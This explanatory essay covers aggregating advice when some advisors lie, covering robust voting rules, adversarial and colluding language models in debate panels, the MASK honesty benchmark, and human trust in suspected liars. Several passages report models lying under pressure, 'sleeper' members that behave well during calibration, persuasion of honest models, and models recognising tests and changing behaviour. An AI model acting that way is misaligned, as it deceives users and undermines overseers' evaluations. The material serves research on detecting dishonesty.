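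Models that persistently argued for wrong answers had an estimated reliability of about 0.18 to 0.24, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for the others. They therefore got negative weights, which in effect reversed their votes. In one case with two adversaries and one honest model, the weighted vote gave the right answer a probability of 89%, while a simple majority vote got it wrong. About 25 questions with known answers were enough to estimate the weights.

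According to Stan and Napoletano, this works only if the unreliability appears in the calibration questions, continues in the same form afterwards and stays with the same member. If the role of adversary rotates among members, weights attached to each member no longer fit. A "sleeper" that behaves well during calibration and turns hostile later keeps its good weight until someone estimates the weights again. The corrupt engineers would also keep theirs unless the calibration included enough of the developer's buildings.

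### The best rule when some experts are adversaries

Even if liars can't be identified, the rule for combining reports can limit their influence. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) looked for the best way to combine the reports of *n* experts when *k* of them are adversaries. In one of their examples, five judges score an athlete, and some of them may have taken bribes to raise or lower the score.

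In Guo and Kong's main model, each expert gives a yes-or-no report and a rule turns the reports into a probability. The adversaries know the truth, see the honest reports and can collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. Guo and Kong judged each rule by its worst-case regret, where regret is the rule's expected error minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest experts' errors are related.

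When error means the distance between the forecast and the truth, the best rule is to discard the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and average the rest, as sports judges already do. Suppose 11 experts report seven yeses and four noes, and two of them may be adversaries. Discarding two of each leaves five yeses and two noes, so the forecast is 5/7, or 71%. With nine or more yeses, only yeses remain and the forecast is 100%.

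Guo and Kong proved that this is the best rule as long as the share of adversaries is below a limit, which depends on the experts' accuracy and on how likely each answer was beforehand. If yes and no start out equally likely and the experts are equally accurate on both, their conditions reduce to

*f* ≤ 1 − 1/(2*c*)

This is the limit for informed liars in a majority vote. In this setting, a rule can use only the number of yes-or-no reports, and beyond the limit no such rule does better than ignoring the experts and always giving the same forecast.

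Below the limit, the regret in this symmetric case is (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)/(1 − 2*f*). For experts with a competence of 0.9, it is 0.10 without adversaries, 0.13 when 20% are adversaries and 0.30 when 40% are. The number of experts doesn't affect the regret, because in the worst case the honest experts' errors are so closely related.

Discarding equal numbers of yeses and noes changes the forecast but never which side is ahead. For example, discarding two of each turns a 7–4 majority into 5–2. Someone making a yes-or-no decision therefore can't use the rule to reverse the result, but can use it to better judge how much confidence to place in that result.

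Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers on different samples of a photo collection and used each one to judge whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats. They then added adversaries that always contradicted the majority of the honest classifiers. Majority voting was correct about 96% of the time, and so was a version of their rule that discards the most extreme reports and follows one of the rest at random. Following a random report without discarding any did much worse, especially with many adversaries. Majority voting did well because the individual classifiers were accurate, which kept the share of adversaries below the limit.

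If errors are squared, so that large ones count disproportionately, the best rule is more cautious. When 20% of the experts are adversaries and the honest ones have a competence of 0.9, even a unanimous yes justifies a forecast of only 87%. This rule requires knowing how accurate the experts are and how likely each answer was beforehand. If the experts' accuracy is unknown, the best worst-case strategy is to ignore them. Both rules also require knowing *k*. For the simpler rule, Guo and Kong found that the loss from a wrong estimate of *k* grows roughly in proportion to how far off the estimate is.

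### When one adversary is enough

These results depend on honest experts being equally accurate and reporting only yes or no. Guo and Kong also considered experts who report probabilities and may differ greatly in what they know. In that case, a single adversary can make the panel useless on a yes-or-no question.

Suppose one expert knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and reports 100% for yes. The other honest experts know nothing and report 50%, and one adversary reports 0%. If the answer were no, the knowledgeable expert would report 0% and the adversary 100%. Someone who doesn't know who is who sees the same set of numbers in both cases, and can do no better than 50%. Adding a thousand more honest experts who know nothing wouldn't help. With *m* possible answers, *m* − 1 adversaries are enough to have the same effect, since each can claim to be certain of a different false answer.

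Guo and Kong conclude that adversaries do the most harm when a few honest experts have most of the information, because an adversary can imitate one of these experts and say the opposite. A majority vote protects against this by giving everyone the same small influence. But when most members are ignorant, they can outvote the one who knows the answer.

Jo and Park tested a different rule on a panel of language models that scored other models' answers. The panel combined the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the individual sets of scores. In one example with eight honest scorers, the panel chose an honest answer when six colluding scorers promoted a bad one, but chose the bad answer when seven did. The honest scorers were still in the majority, but they disagreed among themselves, while the colluders all gave the same extreme scores. The bad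 answer also showed clear signs of tampering, so a subtler one might have needed fewer colluders to win.

### Weak models and lying models

Some experiments with panels of AI models seem to test dishonesty but don't. Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) that panels of seven language models could still work when six members were "malicious". The models exchanged answers, and more confident models had more influence. In one version, the researchers estimated confidence from each model's internal activity, and the panel's final answer was right on all ten questions in each of two tasks.

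But the malicious members were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, and the prompts in the paper are instructions to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues also chose questions that the stronger model would usually get right and the weaker one would often get wrong. The experiment shows that a panel can find its one competent member if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. It provides little evidence about members who lie, because they can also misreport their confidence.

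Lee and colleagues tested what happens when some advisors lie, using the version of the method in which models state their own confidence. They had the adversaries give poor answers while claiming to be completely certain. In one test, four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries discussed problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Afterward, the honest models' majority answer was right on only 10% of the problems.

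Lee and colleagues then had each model judge the others' answers for itself and let it discard up to three that it scored below its own. The honest majority was right 93.3% of the time. Against these adversaries, even this better form of discussion did slightly worse than an immediate vote, which would have gone 4–3 to the right answer every time because all four honest models were right on every problem before discussion.

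Discussion helped more when some honest members were weak. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a panel of small models had four stronger honest members, two weaker honest members and one adversary. In one arrangement, the weaker members' accuracy rose from 43% to 60% when the models judged each other's answers, and the stronger members' from 68% to 71%. The errors corrected this way were the "temporary" faults that discussion can repair. The tests covered only one kind of adversary, and a liar that argued more skilfully might do more harm.

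### When liars can argue

The tolerance inequality assumes that liars control only their own votes. If they can also persuade honest members, they lower *c*, and the panel can tolerate fewer liars.

It is unclear how often lying language models persuade honest ones. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five models debated, then another model, the orchestrator, read their answers and arguments and decided. At most 3.26% of the honest models that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports far more persuasion. On average, 44.8% of the honest models ended up privately holding the false answer with one adversary in the discussion, compared with 0.6% with none and 60.5% with three.

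The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured. *Believed but Not Said* asked models for their private answers and found that they held the false answer far more often in private than they endorsed it in public. Liu and colleagues looked at the answers models gave in the debate. The questions and the form of the discussion also differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But if models often hide a change of mind, their public answers will understate a liar's influence.

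Adding honest models did little to reduce the adversary's influence. When one honest model talked to one adversary, it ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In a group of ten with one adversary, the rate on the same questions was 39.3%, although the adversary wrote only a tenth of the messages. The honest models helped spread the false answer. In the group of ten, a third of the models that had known the right answer beforehand still ended up with the false one.

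Liu and colleagues' debates also show how a panel can benefit from having someone read the arguments. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a majority vote must give the false answer when more than half the members are corrupt and all of them give that answer. In the debates, three colluding models out of five changed the orchestrator's answer from right to wrong on only 28.3% of the questions that the panel had otherwise answered correctly. When three adversaries each chose a wrong answer independently, the rate was 11.3%. This fits the point about scattered errors, since competing false answers are weaker than one false answer with three supporters. The percentages correspond to 15 and 6 questions out of 53, so the exact rates are uncertain.

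Those figures are for GPT-4o. With three colluding members, the rate fell to 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so better models seem to be much harder to mislead this way. But relying on an orchestrator gives an adversary a single target. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the orchestrator instead of the panel members, the final answer was wrong every time.

An adversary who only wants to prevent a decision may not need to get a false answer accepted. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to agree on a number that one of the honest members had proposed at the start. No number was better than another, so the test measured agreement, not truth. When the researchers added one to four disruptors to eight honest models, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result.

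Warning groups about possible disruptors made them less likely to reach a valid agreement, even when every member was honest. With no disruptors present, groups of the larger model that Berdoz and colleagues tested reached a valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention disruptors and in 59.1% when the instructions warned that there might be some.

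## How can one tell a mistaken advisor from one who misreports?

To tell whether an advisor was mistaken or lying, an investigator needs more than a false report or an accuracy figure. The investigator also needs a second observation that depends on what the advisor believes and that the advisor has less to gain by distorting.

Suppose a mechanic tells customers that a cheap brand of brake pad is perfectly safe. He probably believes this, rightly or wrongly, if he has the same pads on his own car, and probably doesn't if he pays twice as much for another brand.

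For the second observation, researchers have used financial advisors' own investments, stock analysts' earnings forecasts and language models' answers to neutral questions.

### What financial advisors do with their own money

Many financial advisors charge clients no direct fee and earn commissions on the mutual funds they sell. Their clients often end up with expensive, actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments instead of tracking a market index. Critics suspect that advisors recommend these funds for the commissions. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* by looking at what Canadian advisors bought for themselves.

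In a 2016 draft of the paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues described records from two fund dealers for 1999 to 2013. The records covered almost 500,000 clients and 4,407 advisors, 3,276 of whom kept a personal portfolio at their own firm.

| | Clients | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio in index funds and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average yearly expenses of the funds they bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
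| Average rank of those funds by past-year return (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Turnover in non-retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return after all fees and commissions, adjusted for risk | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The last row compares each group's return with what investments of similar risk would have earned. Before fees, neither group did measurably worse than that benchmark, so most of the shortfall is the cost of the funds. The advisors paid that cost too, and they chased past winners and traded often, as their clients did. This suggests that most of them were honest but not very competent.

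The clients' habits did come from the advisors. Some clients had to change advisors because theirs died, retired or resigned. Before the change, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase by the future advisor. Afterward, the share was more than four times as high.

The same method can also point to misreporting. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, who found that real estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices. The agents seem to have known that waiting brings a higher price, but their clients didn't get the benefit.

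### Were the advisors putting on a show?

An advisor might buy bad funds just to be able to tell clients, "I own this one myself." The portfolio would then be part of the sales pitch and would be no evidence of what the advisor believes. Clients could see an advisor's portfolio only if the advisor showed it to them. Linnainmaa and colleagues ran three further tests.

The researchers first followed more than 400 advisors who stopped advising, nearly 90% of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. These former advisors no longer had clients to persuade, yet they still favored active funds and chased returns, though slightly less than before. Their average expenses fell by 0.14 percentage points, but only because they moved some money into bonds. Their funds were as expensive as before compared with others of the same type.

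Advisors whose own portfolios were large relative to their clients' assets matched their clients' habits more closely than advisors with relatively small portfolios did. For return chasing, the coefficient linking an advisor's habits to the clients' was 0.36 for advisors with the largest relative portfolios and 0.11 for those with the smallest. If advisors had been imitating their clients for show, the pattern should have been the reverse, because the pretense costs more when an advisor has more money at stake.

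An advisor who bought bad funds only for show would have no reason to buy bad funds that clients didn't own. About a fifth of the advisors' purchases were funds that none of their clients held or were buying. These funds were more expensive and riskier than the ones clients bought. The advisors would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more per year if they had held the same portfolios as their clients.

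These tests make deliberate deception an unlikely explanation for most of the bad advice, but they don't rule it out for every advisor. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that advisors sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Advisors also earned commissions on their personal purchases, so their own accounts weren't completely free of the incentive. Those commissions were worth about 0.66 percentage points a year after other charges, much less than the funds cost them.

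It is harder to tell whether commissions led some advisors to deceive themselves, like a salesman who comes to believe in a worthless product, because they might keep those beliefs after retiring. Linnainmaa and colleagues also suggest that people may become advisors partly because they already believe in active management. Only the advisors who deceived themselves might have had better beliefs if they had been paid differently.

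Comparing what advisors recommend with what they do themselves also works less well when their needs differ from the client's. A 30-year-old advisor may hold risky funds and honestly tell a retired client to avoid them. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging advice about costs, which nearly everyone wants to keep low, than advice about risk.

### Two reports from the same analyst

Banks employ analysts who recommend stocks, and also earn fees by underwriting, or organizing the sale of, companies' new shares. Analysts are more likely to recommend a stock if their bank underwrote it. They may be trying to please the company, or the bank may have sought the company's business because its analyst sincerely liked the stock.

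*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007 working paper, revised 2014) separated these explanations by using analysts' published recommendations, which run from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and their published forecasts of a company's earnings for the year.

Stock analysts have more reason to inflate their recommendations than their earnings forecasts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found from trading records that large investors allow for the upward bias in recommendations but small investors don't. An analyst who inflates a recommendation can therefore attract small investors with little harm to their reputation among large ones. Inflating a forecast gains the analyst less, because small investors tend to buy after any forecast revision, up or down, while large investors respond to its direction. Company managers also like strong recommendations, but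 shortly before results come out they prefer a modest forecast that the company can "meet or beat".

Suppose the average analyst rates a stock "buy" and expects earnings of $2.00 a share. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic might say "strong buy" and forecast $2.10. One who says "strong buy" but forecasts $1.90 looks more like someone telling different audiences different things.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured each analyst's optimism relative to the average of other analysts. Using data on US companies from the mid-1990s to 2008, they mainly compared recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same stock on the same day. When the analyst's bank had not recently underwritten the company, more optimistic recommendations came with slightly more optimistic forecasts, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the bank had recently underwritten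 the company, more optimistic recommendations came with significantly more pessimistic forecasts. Analysts at these banks were also slower to downgrade a stock, but no slower to revise their forecasts.

The researchers then used the gap between the two kinds of optimism to classify individual analysts. An analyst who had distorted strategically on a stock had a 62% chance of doing so at the next opportunity, compared with 49% for one who had not. An analyst with a record of distortion was about equally likely to repeat it whether or not the bank had underwritten the stock. A client who only checked for underwriting ties would therefore miss many of the analysts who distort.

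### How much the gap reveals about one analyst

The difference between 62% and 49% shows that the gap isn't pure chance, but it is weak evidence about any one analyst. If an analyst's next report depended only on these two probabilities, the gap would appear about 56% of the time in the long run (0.49/(0.49 + 0.38) ≈ 0.56). Seeing it once would raise the probability of seeing it next time from 56% to 62%.

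Malmendier and Shanthikumar found a bigger difference, 75% against 34%, when they also counted cases in which an analyst issued a new forecast but left an old recommendation in place. They argue that delaying a downgrade is a way to distort. But this method can count the same old recommendation several times in a row, which would make analysts look more consistent even if some had merely neglected to update it.

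By this measure, more than half of all analysts distorted strategically. That figure probably includes some honest ones, because one noisy measure of optimism will exceed another about half the time by chance. An honest analyst's recommendation can also be more optimistic than their forecast because the two concern different things. An analyst may sincerely expect a company to have a bad year and still think its stock is cheap, and one who often thinks this way would show the same gap repeatedly.

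The forecast isn't a reliable measure of belief either. If managers persuade analysts to lower their forecasts, an analyst who gives an honest recommendation and a falsely low forecast will show the same gap as one who gives an honest forecast and an inflated recommendation. The gap can still indicate dishonesty, since both analysts are misreporting, but it doesn't show which report is false or how far either one is from what the analyst thinks.

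### Asking a model with and without pressure

A researcher can ask a language model the same question with and without a reason to lie, as Ren and colleagues did in the MASK benchmark.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 scenarios concerns a checkable fact. The model first gets a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to say something false, for example by having it write publicity for an organization with something to hide. In separate conversations, the researchers then ask the model directly about the fact three times. For yes-or-no questions, they also ask two related questions to see whether its answers are consistent. Another model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers.

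| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and true | The same | Honest | Accurate |
| Consistent and true | False | Lie | Accurate |
| Consistent and false | The same | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Consistent and false | True | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Consistent and true | Evasive | Not a lie | Accurate |
| Inconsistent | Anything | Not a lie | Counts as inaccurate |

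The honesty score is the share of scenarios in which the model did not lie, so it includes evasions and cases where the model had no consistent belief.

In early 2025, Ren and colleagues listed lie rates for ten leading models, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. None of the models they charted gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of scenarios. To check their method, the researchers had people label 150 examples by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier answer was true, and its admissions and denials matched the benchmark 83.6% of the time.

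Larger models were more accurate but tended to score lower on honesty, and the scoring may partly explain this. The benchmark can record a lie only when it has found a consistent belief, and larger models gave consistent answers to neutral questions more often. A small model with inconsistent beliefs therefore has fewer chances to be recorded as lying. Ren and colleagues concluded only that more capable models "do not necessarily become more honest".

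MASK also misses some lies, because it checks only one fact per scenario. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a scenario about rodents at a church. The model didn't lie about whether the staff knew of the problem, which was the fact being tested, but it invented other details, such as that the rodents were only in outlying buildings. MASK scored this as honest. The paper argues that such errors matter less for comparing models than for judging whether a particular answer was a lie. Newer collections cover more kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes one called Liar's Bench, which includes strategic omissions and true but irrelevant answers.

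### Scores on newer models

Many of the 2025 scores are now out of date. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning had reached 95% on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished scenarios. Several models from earlier that year scored between 42% and 60%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, lists 2026 scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

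Other developers' models vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores around 45% for Meta's Code World Model and most of the models compared with it, but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

It is unclear whether more capable models are now more honest. *Smarter Models Lie Less* argues that they are, at least on this benchmark, but acknowledges that the correlation isn't strong. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports tests of seven newer models, most of which still fit the old pattern of high accuracy and low honesty. Two were among the most accurate and were also much more honest than their size would predict. The simplest explanation is that honesty under pressure depends largely on how developers train a model, and that some now train for honesty.

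The effect of such training may not last from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the company's other models since Mythos Preview. It was more willing, when instructed, to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning identified these claims as false but described the request as "low-harm".

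The reasoning text gives further evidence of what the model believes, and here it rules out ignorance. But it doesn't show whether the model was dishonest in the ordinary sense. A person who asks for an essay claiming that the moon landing was faked may know that it wasn't, and nobody is deceived unless the essay reaches someone who takes it seriously. In the same system card, Anthropic reported from a separate audit that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A user who relies on the model to report on its own work would probably care more about that result than about the MASK score.

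Willingness to lie is also different from skill at lying. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models played a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players. The models' scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, did not significantly predict how often they won as impostors. GPT-5 scored high on honesty and was about average as an impostor. With only 12 models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

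### When the advisor distorts both observations

All three methods assume that the second observation reveals what the advisor believes. If the advisor distorts it as well, the result can be wrong in either direction.

Suppose an advisor answers the same yes-or-no question twice, and the second answer matches the belief with probability *g*. If the advisor misreports independently on the two occasions, the answers agree with probability *a*, where

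2*a* − 1 = (2*h* − 1)(2*g* − 1)

This is the same product formula as for report accuracy, with two reports in place of a belief and a report. If *h* is 0.95 and *g* is 0.90, the answers agree 86% of the time. An investigator who treated the second answer as the advisor's belief would conclude that *h* was 0.86 and overestimate how often the advisor lied by a factor of almost three.

An advisor who distorts both answers in the same way will be consistent, so the investigator will think he is honest but mistaken. MASK could misclassify the censored Chinese models for this reason, since they often gave false answers even to plain questions. If those answers were consistent, MASK would record them as the model's beliefs and score the model as honest but inaccurate.

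Disagreement between an advisor's answers is therefore better evidence than agreement. If two answers to the same question differ, at least one of them doesn't match what the advisor believes, provided that the belief didn't change in between. If the two answers differ on 30% of questions, the misreporting rates for the first and second answers must add up to at least 30%. If the answers always agree, *h* could be anything from 0 to 1 unless the investigator has another reason to trust one of them.

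A third observation can help. Suppose that an advisor's first and second answers agree 86% of the time, the first and third 77%, and the second and third 74%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. If the distortions are independent, the first answer's distance from chance is the square root of 0.72 × 0.54/0.48, which is 0.9. Its honesty, the rate at which it matches the advisor's belief, is therefore (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for the second answer and 80% for the third. The investigator still has to assume that the answers are usually honest, as Laplace assumed that his three judges were usually right. The calculation also fails if one motive distorts all three answers, as when a salesman praises a fund, forecasts high returns for it and buys some to impress clients.

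Observing an advisor act under a different motive is therefore better than repeating the same question. This is why the portfolios of retired advisors were useful. It also helps if the advisor doesn't expect anyone to make the comparison. In another 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues noted that their ability to link advisors to the advisors' personal portfolios was incidental, so advisors had no reason to prepare for it.

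AI developers can't easily hide the fact that they are testing a model if it recognizes tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model's behavior changed as a result. The same problem could arise in MASK, which was separate from the audit. If a model answers a pressure prompt honestly because it recognizes the prompt as a test, its score will overstate its honesty in ordinary use.

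Training on similar tests could have the same effect. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in 2025, well above the company's own limit of 50%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The company says in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it measures lying with a modified version of MASK and penalizes harmful tendencies during training, sometimes in situations designed to bring them out. A better score after such training could mean that the model has become more honest in general, or only in situations that resemble the test. An investigator would need a different kind of test to find out which.

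### When the advisor has no stable belief

If an advisor has no settled view, two of his answers may differ without either being a lie. An analyst who has to publish a rating and a forecast for a company he hardly knows may more or less guess at both. His rating will then be more optimistic than his forecast about half the time, and in those cases Malmendier and Shanthikumar's measure will class him as a strategic distorter.

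MASK guards against this by requiring consistent neutral answers before it credits a model with a belief. Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. Its three direct answers will match one time in four, and its answers to the two related questions will both fit them one time in four, so the benchmark will credit it with a belief on one question in 16. Its answer under pressure will contradict half of these beliefs, so the benchmark will record a lie on about 3% of questions.

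The coin-tossing model would thus score about 97% for honesty on these questions, close to the best models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard. It would score about 3% for accuracy, because a missing belief counts as inaccurate. One therefore has to read the two scores together, even though they measure separate properties.

The check isn't available for about 27% of the scenarios, in which the prompt itself supplies the facts. For these, the benchmark assumes that the model believes the prompt. This is usually reasonable, but the benchmark could count a model as lying when it honestly says that it doubts the prompt.

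A model can also get a high honesty score while evading many questions. Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models. If a model with a score of 95% is in the middle of that range, it openly stated its belief in only about 65% of scenarios. In another 30% it either avoided the question or had no consistent belief to report, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases.

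## Should a dishonest advisor be trusted less than an equally accurate honest one?

Suppose a client knows why two advisors are each wrong about a fifth of the questions. One is sincerely mistaken, while the other nearly always knows the answer but sometimes lies. Both have an *r* of 0.80. Psychologists have found that people rely less on an advisor they suspect of lying, even when they know the advice is equally accurate. Whether this is a mistake depends largely on whether both advisors are still 80% likely to be right about the next question.

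### How much people discount a suspected lie

In most experiments on advice, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate and may then revise the first one. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 400 coins, hears an advisor say 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

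Uriel Haran and Shaul Shalvi ran five experiments for *The Implicit Honesty Premium* (2020) to compare two reasons for doubting advice. Some participants had reason to suspect an honest error, such as from lack of knowledge. Others had reason to suspect deliberate bias, and they gave the advice less weight. The difference remained when Haran and Shalvi held accuracy equal and told participants how accurate the advice was.

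Bailey and colleagues included four of these experiments, with 976 participants who could earn more by being accurate. The average weight of advice ranged from 0.41 to 0.51. These averages combine both kinds of suspicion, so they don't measure the honesty effect. They do suggest that participants made considerable use of advice they had reason to doubt.

Haran and Shalvi's effect appeared even when participants rated the two kinds of advice equally good and wanted them equally, so a belief that liars know less can't easily explain it. People do judge wrongdoers to be less competent, as *Unethical and Inept* found in six studies with 1,567 participants. *Better be wrong than do wrong* (2020), an earlier version of Haran and Shalvi's work, found that participants associated honest error with chance and deliberate bias with human causes. Haran and Shalvi think that this affects how far people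 rely on their own judgment. Participants may feel able to outguess a liar but not bad luck, which would be a mistake, because an equally accurate liar is no easier to beat than an honest advisor.

In a much smaller experiment, reported in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of Jaquiery's Oxford thesis, participants guessed the dates of historical events with help from two advisors. A computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way, but participants read that one of them "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". When participants judged a piece of advice to be honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.48 if it came from that advisor and 0.67 if it came from the other. The standardized difference was 0.78, which is large by the usual conventions, but there were only 15 participants. Nobody told them that the advisors were equally accurate,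 and the warning gave them good reason to expect worse advice. The experiment therefore shows how strongly suspicion affected them, but not whether they valued honesty in itself or expected the suspect advisor to be less accurate.

### Values, motives and incentives

People also respond to an advisor's motives when nobody is lying. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding and mining. Each student had two advisors, one whose figures were typically off by 5% and another typically off by 20%. One advisor appeared to agree with the student about five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and the other appeared to disagree about all five.

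After 16 rounds with feedback, students made 16 more estimates without it. They gave the more accurate advisor about one and a half times the weight of the other, a score of about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means relying equally on both. If the advisors' errors were independent, the best weighted average would have given the more accurate one 16 times the weight, so the students relied on that advisor too little. They also relied more on an advisor who shared their values, although values had no bearing on accuracy. There was no significant interaction between the two effects.

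In *When does competence matter*, Zheng et al. (2023) ran four experiments based on the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to hand to another, who may return some of it. They did find an interaction, with competence increasing trust only when the other player's character was good. Trusting someone with money differs from believing them, but the product formula implies a similar interaction for advice, because extra competence doesn't improve the reports of an advisor who lies half the time. Twyman and colleagues had no liars in their experiment, which may be why competence and motives didn't interact there.

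Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how much a rational listener should discount advice from someone with a stake in it. In their model, a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing the listener's reward, *R*_L, against the speaker's own, *R*_S:

*λR*_L + (1 − *λ*)*R*_S

Here *λ* is 0 for a selfish speaker and 1 for a fully benevolent one. The listener infers what the recommendation implies about *R*_L. Suppose a credit card would leave the listener $50 worse off, and the speaker earns a bonus if the listener signs up. A speaker who follows the formula strictly will recommend the card for a $10 bonus only if *λ* is below 1/6. The threshold is 2/3 for a $100 bonus and 0.95 for a $1,000 bonus. A larger bonus makes the recommendation weaker evidence that the card is good, but the effect is smaller if the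 speaker cares about the listener.

In the first experiment, 626 people rated recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine. For the card, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, who got a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Average ratings for the 16 combinations in each scenario correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because the researchers fitted three of its parameters to the data, and many simpler models would also predict that trust falls with the bonus and rises with closeness. The second experiment, with 555 people, was a better test. When speaker and listener shared the payoff, larger incentives increased trust, whereas someone who simply distrusted anyone with money at stake would have trusted the speaker less.

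In this model, a bonus matters only because it makes the recommendation less likely to be right. The model has no further penalty for dishonesty, so a listener who knew that two advisors were equally accurate in the case at hand would trust them equally. Haran and Shalvi's participants, however, penalized dishonesty beyond its effect on accuracy.

Outside such experiments, people may discount advice too little or too much. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes a 2005 study by Cain and colleagues in which advisors estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the other person guessed high. The advisors gave inflated estimates, and people who didn't know about the incentive substantially overestimated the value. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) cites that study as evidence that people may not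 discount conflicted advice enough. It also cites a 2020 study by Sah and Feiler in which people discounted useful, high-quality advice because the advisor had a conflict of interest.

### The case for equal trust

Suppose a sincere advisor's judgments are correct 80% of the time (*c* = 0.80), while a liar's are correct 95% of the time (*c* = 0.95) but the liar reports them faithfully only five times in six and otherwise reports the opposite. The liar's reports are then true with probability 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6, or 0.80, so both advisors have the same reliability, *r*. If damp and dry houses are equally common and either advisor says that a house is dry, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is. A client who lowers those odds to 3 to 1 when the report comes from the liar will, over many such houses, turn down some that were worth buying. The client may have moral reasons to avoid doing business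 with a liar, but these don't make the report less likely to be true.

This argument requires that the 80% be correct for this kind of question, for the particular answer the advisor gave, and under the advisor's current incentives. An experiment that discloses the accuracy of a single piece of advice comes close to meeting these conditions, so the extra discount Haran and Shalvi found there looks like an error. Jaquiery's chapter partly excuses it on the grounds that participants bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can be very harmful and nobody gives them a reliable accuracy figure.

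### Lies favor someone

The condition about the particular answer often fails for a liar. Suppose the sincere surveyor is wrong about 20% of damp houses and 20% of dry ones. A second surveyor always knows the truth but secretly works for the sellers and calls 40% of the damp houses dry. If half the houses are damp, both surveyors are right 80% of the time. The table shows the average loss per house for two buyers. The cautious buyer loses $15,000 by buying a damp house and $5,000 by missing a dry one. The eager buyer loses $5,000 by buying a damp house and $15,000 by missing a dry one.

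| | Cautious buyer | Eager buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the sincere surveyor | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Follows the lying surveyor | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Makes the best choice without advice | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The cautious buyer would do better buying nothing than following the liar, because 29% of the houses the liar calls dry are damp. The eager buyer, who minds missing a good house more than buying a damp one, should prefer the liar. Sellers usually gain at the buyer's expense, so the cautious buyer's position is probably more common.

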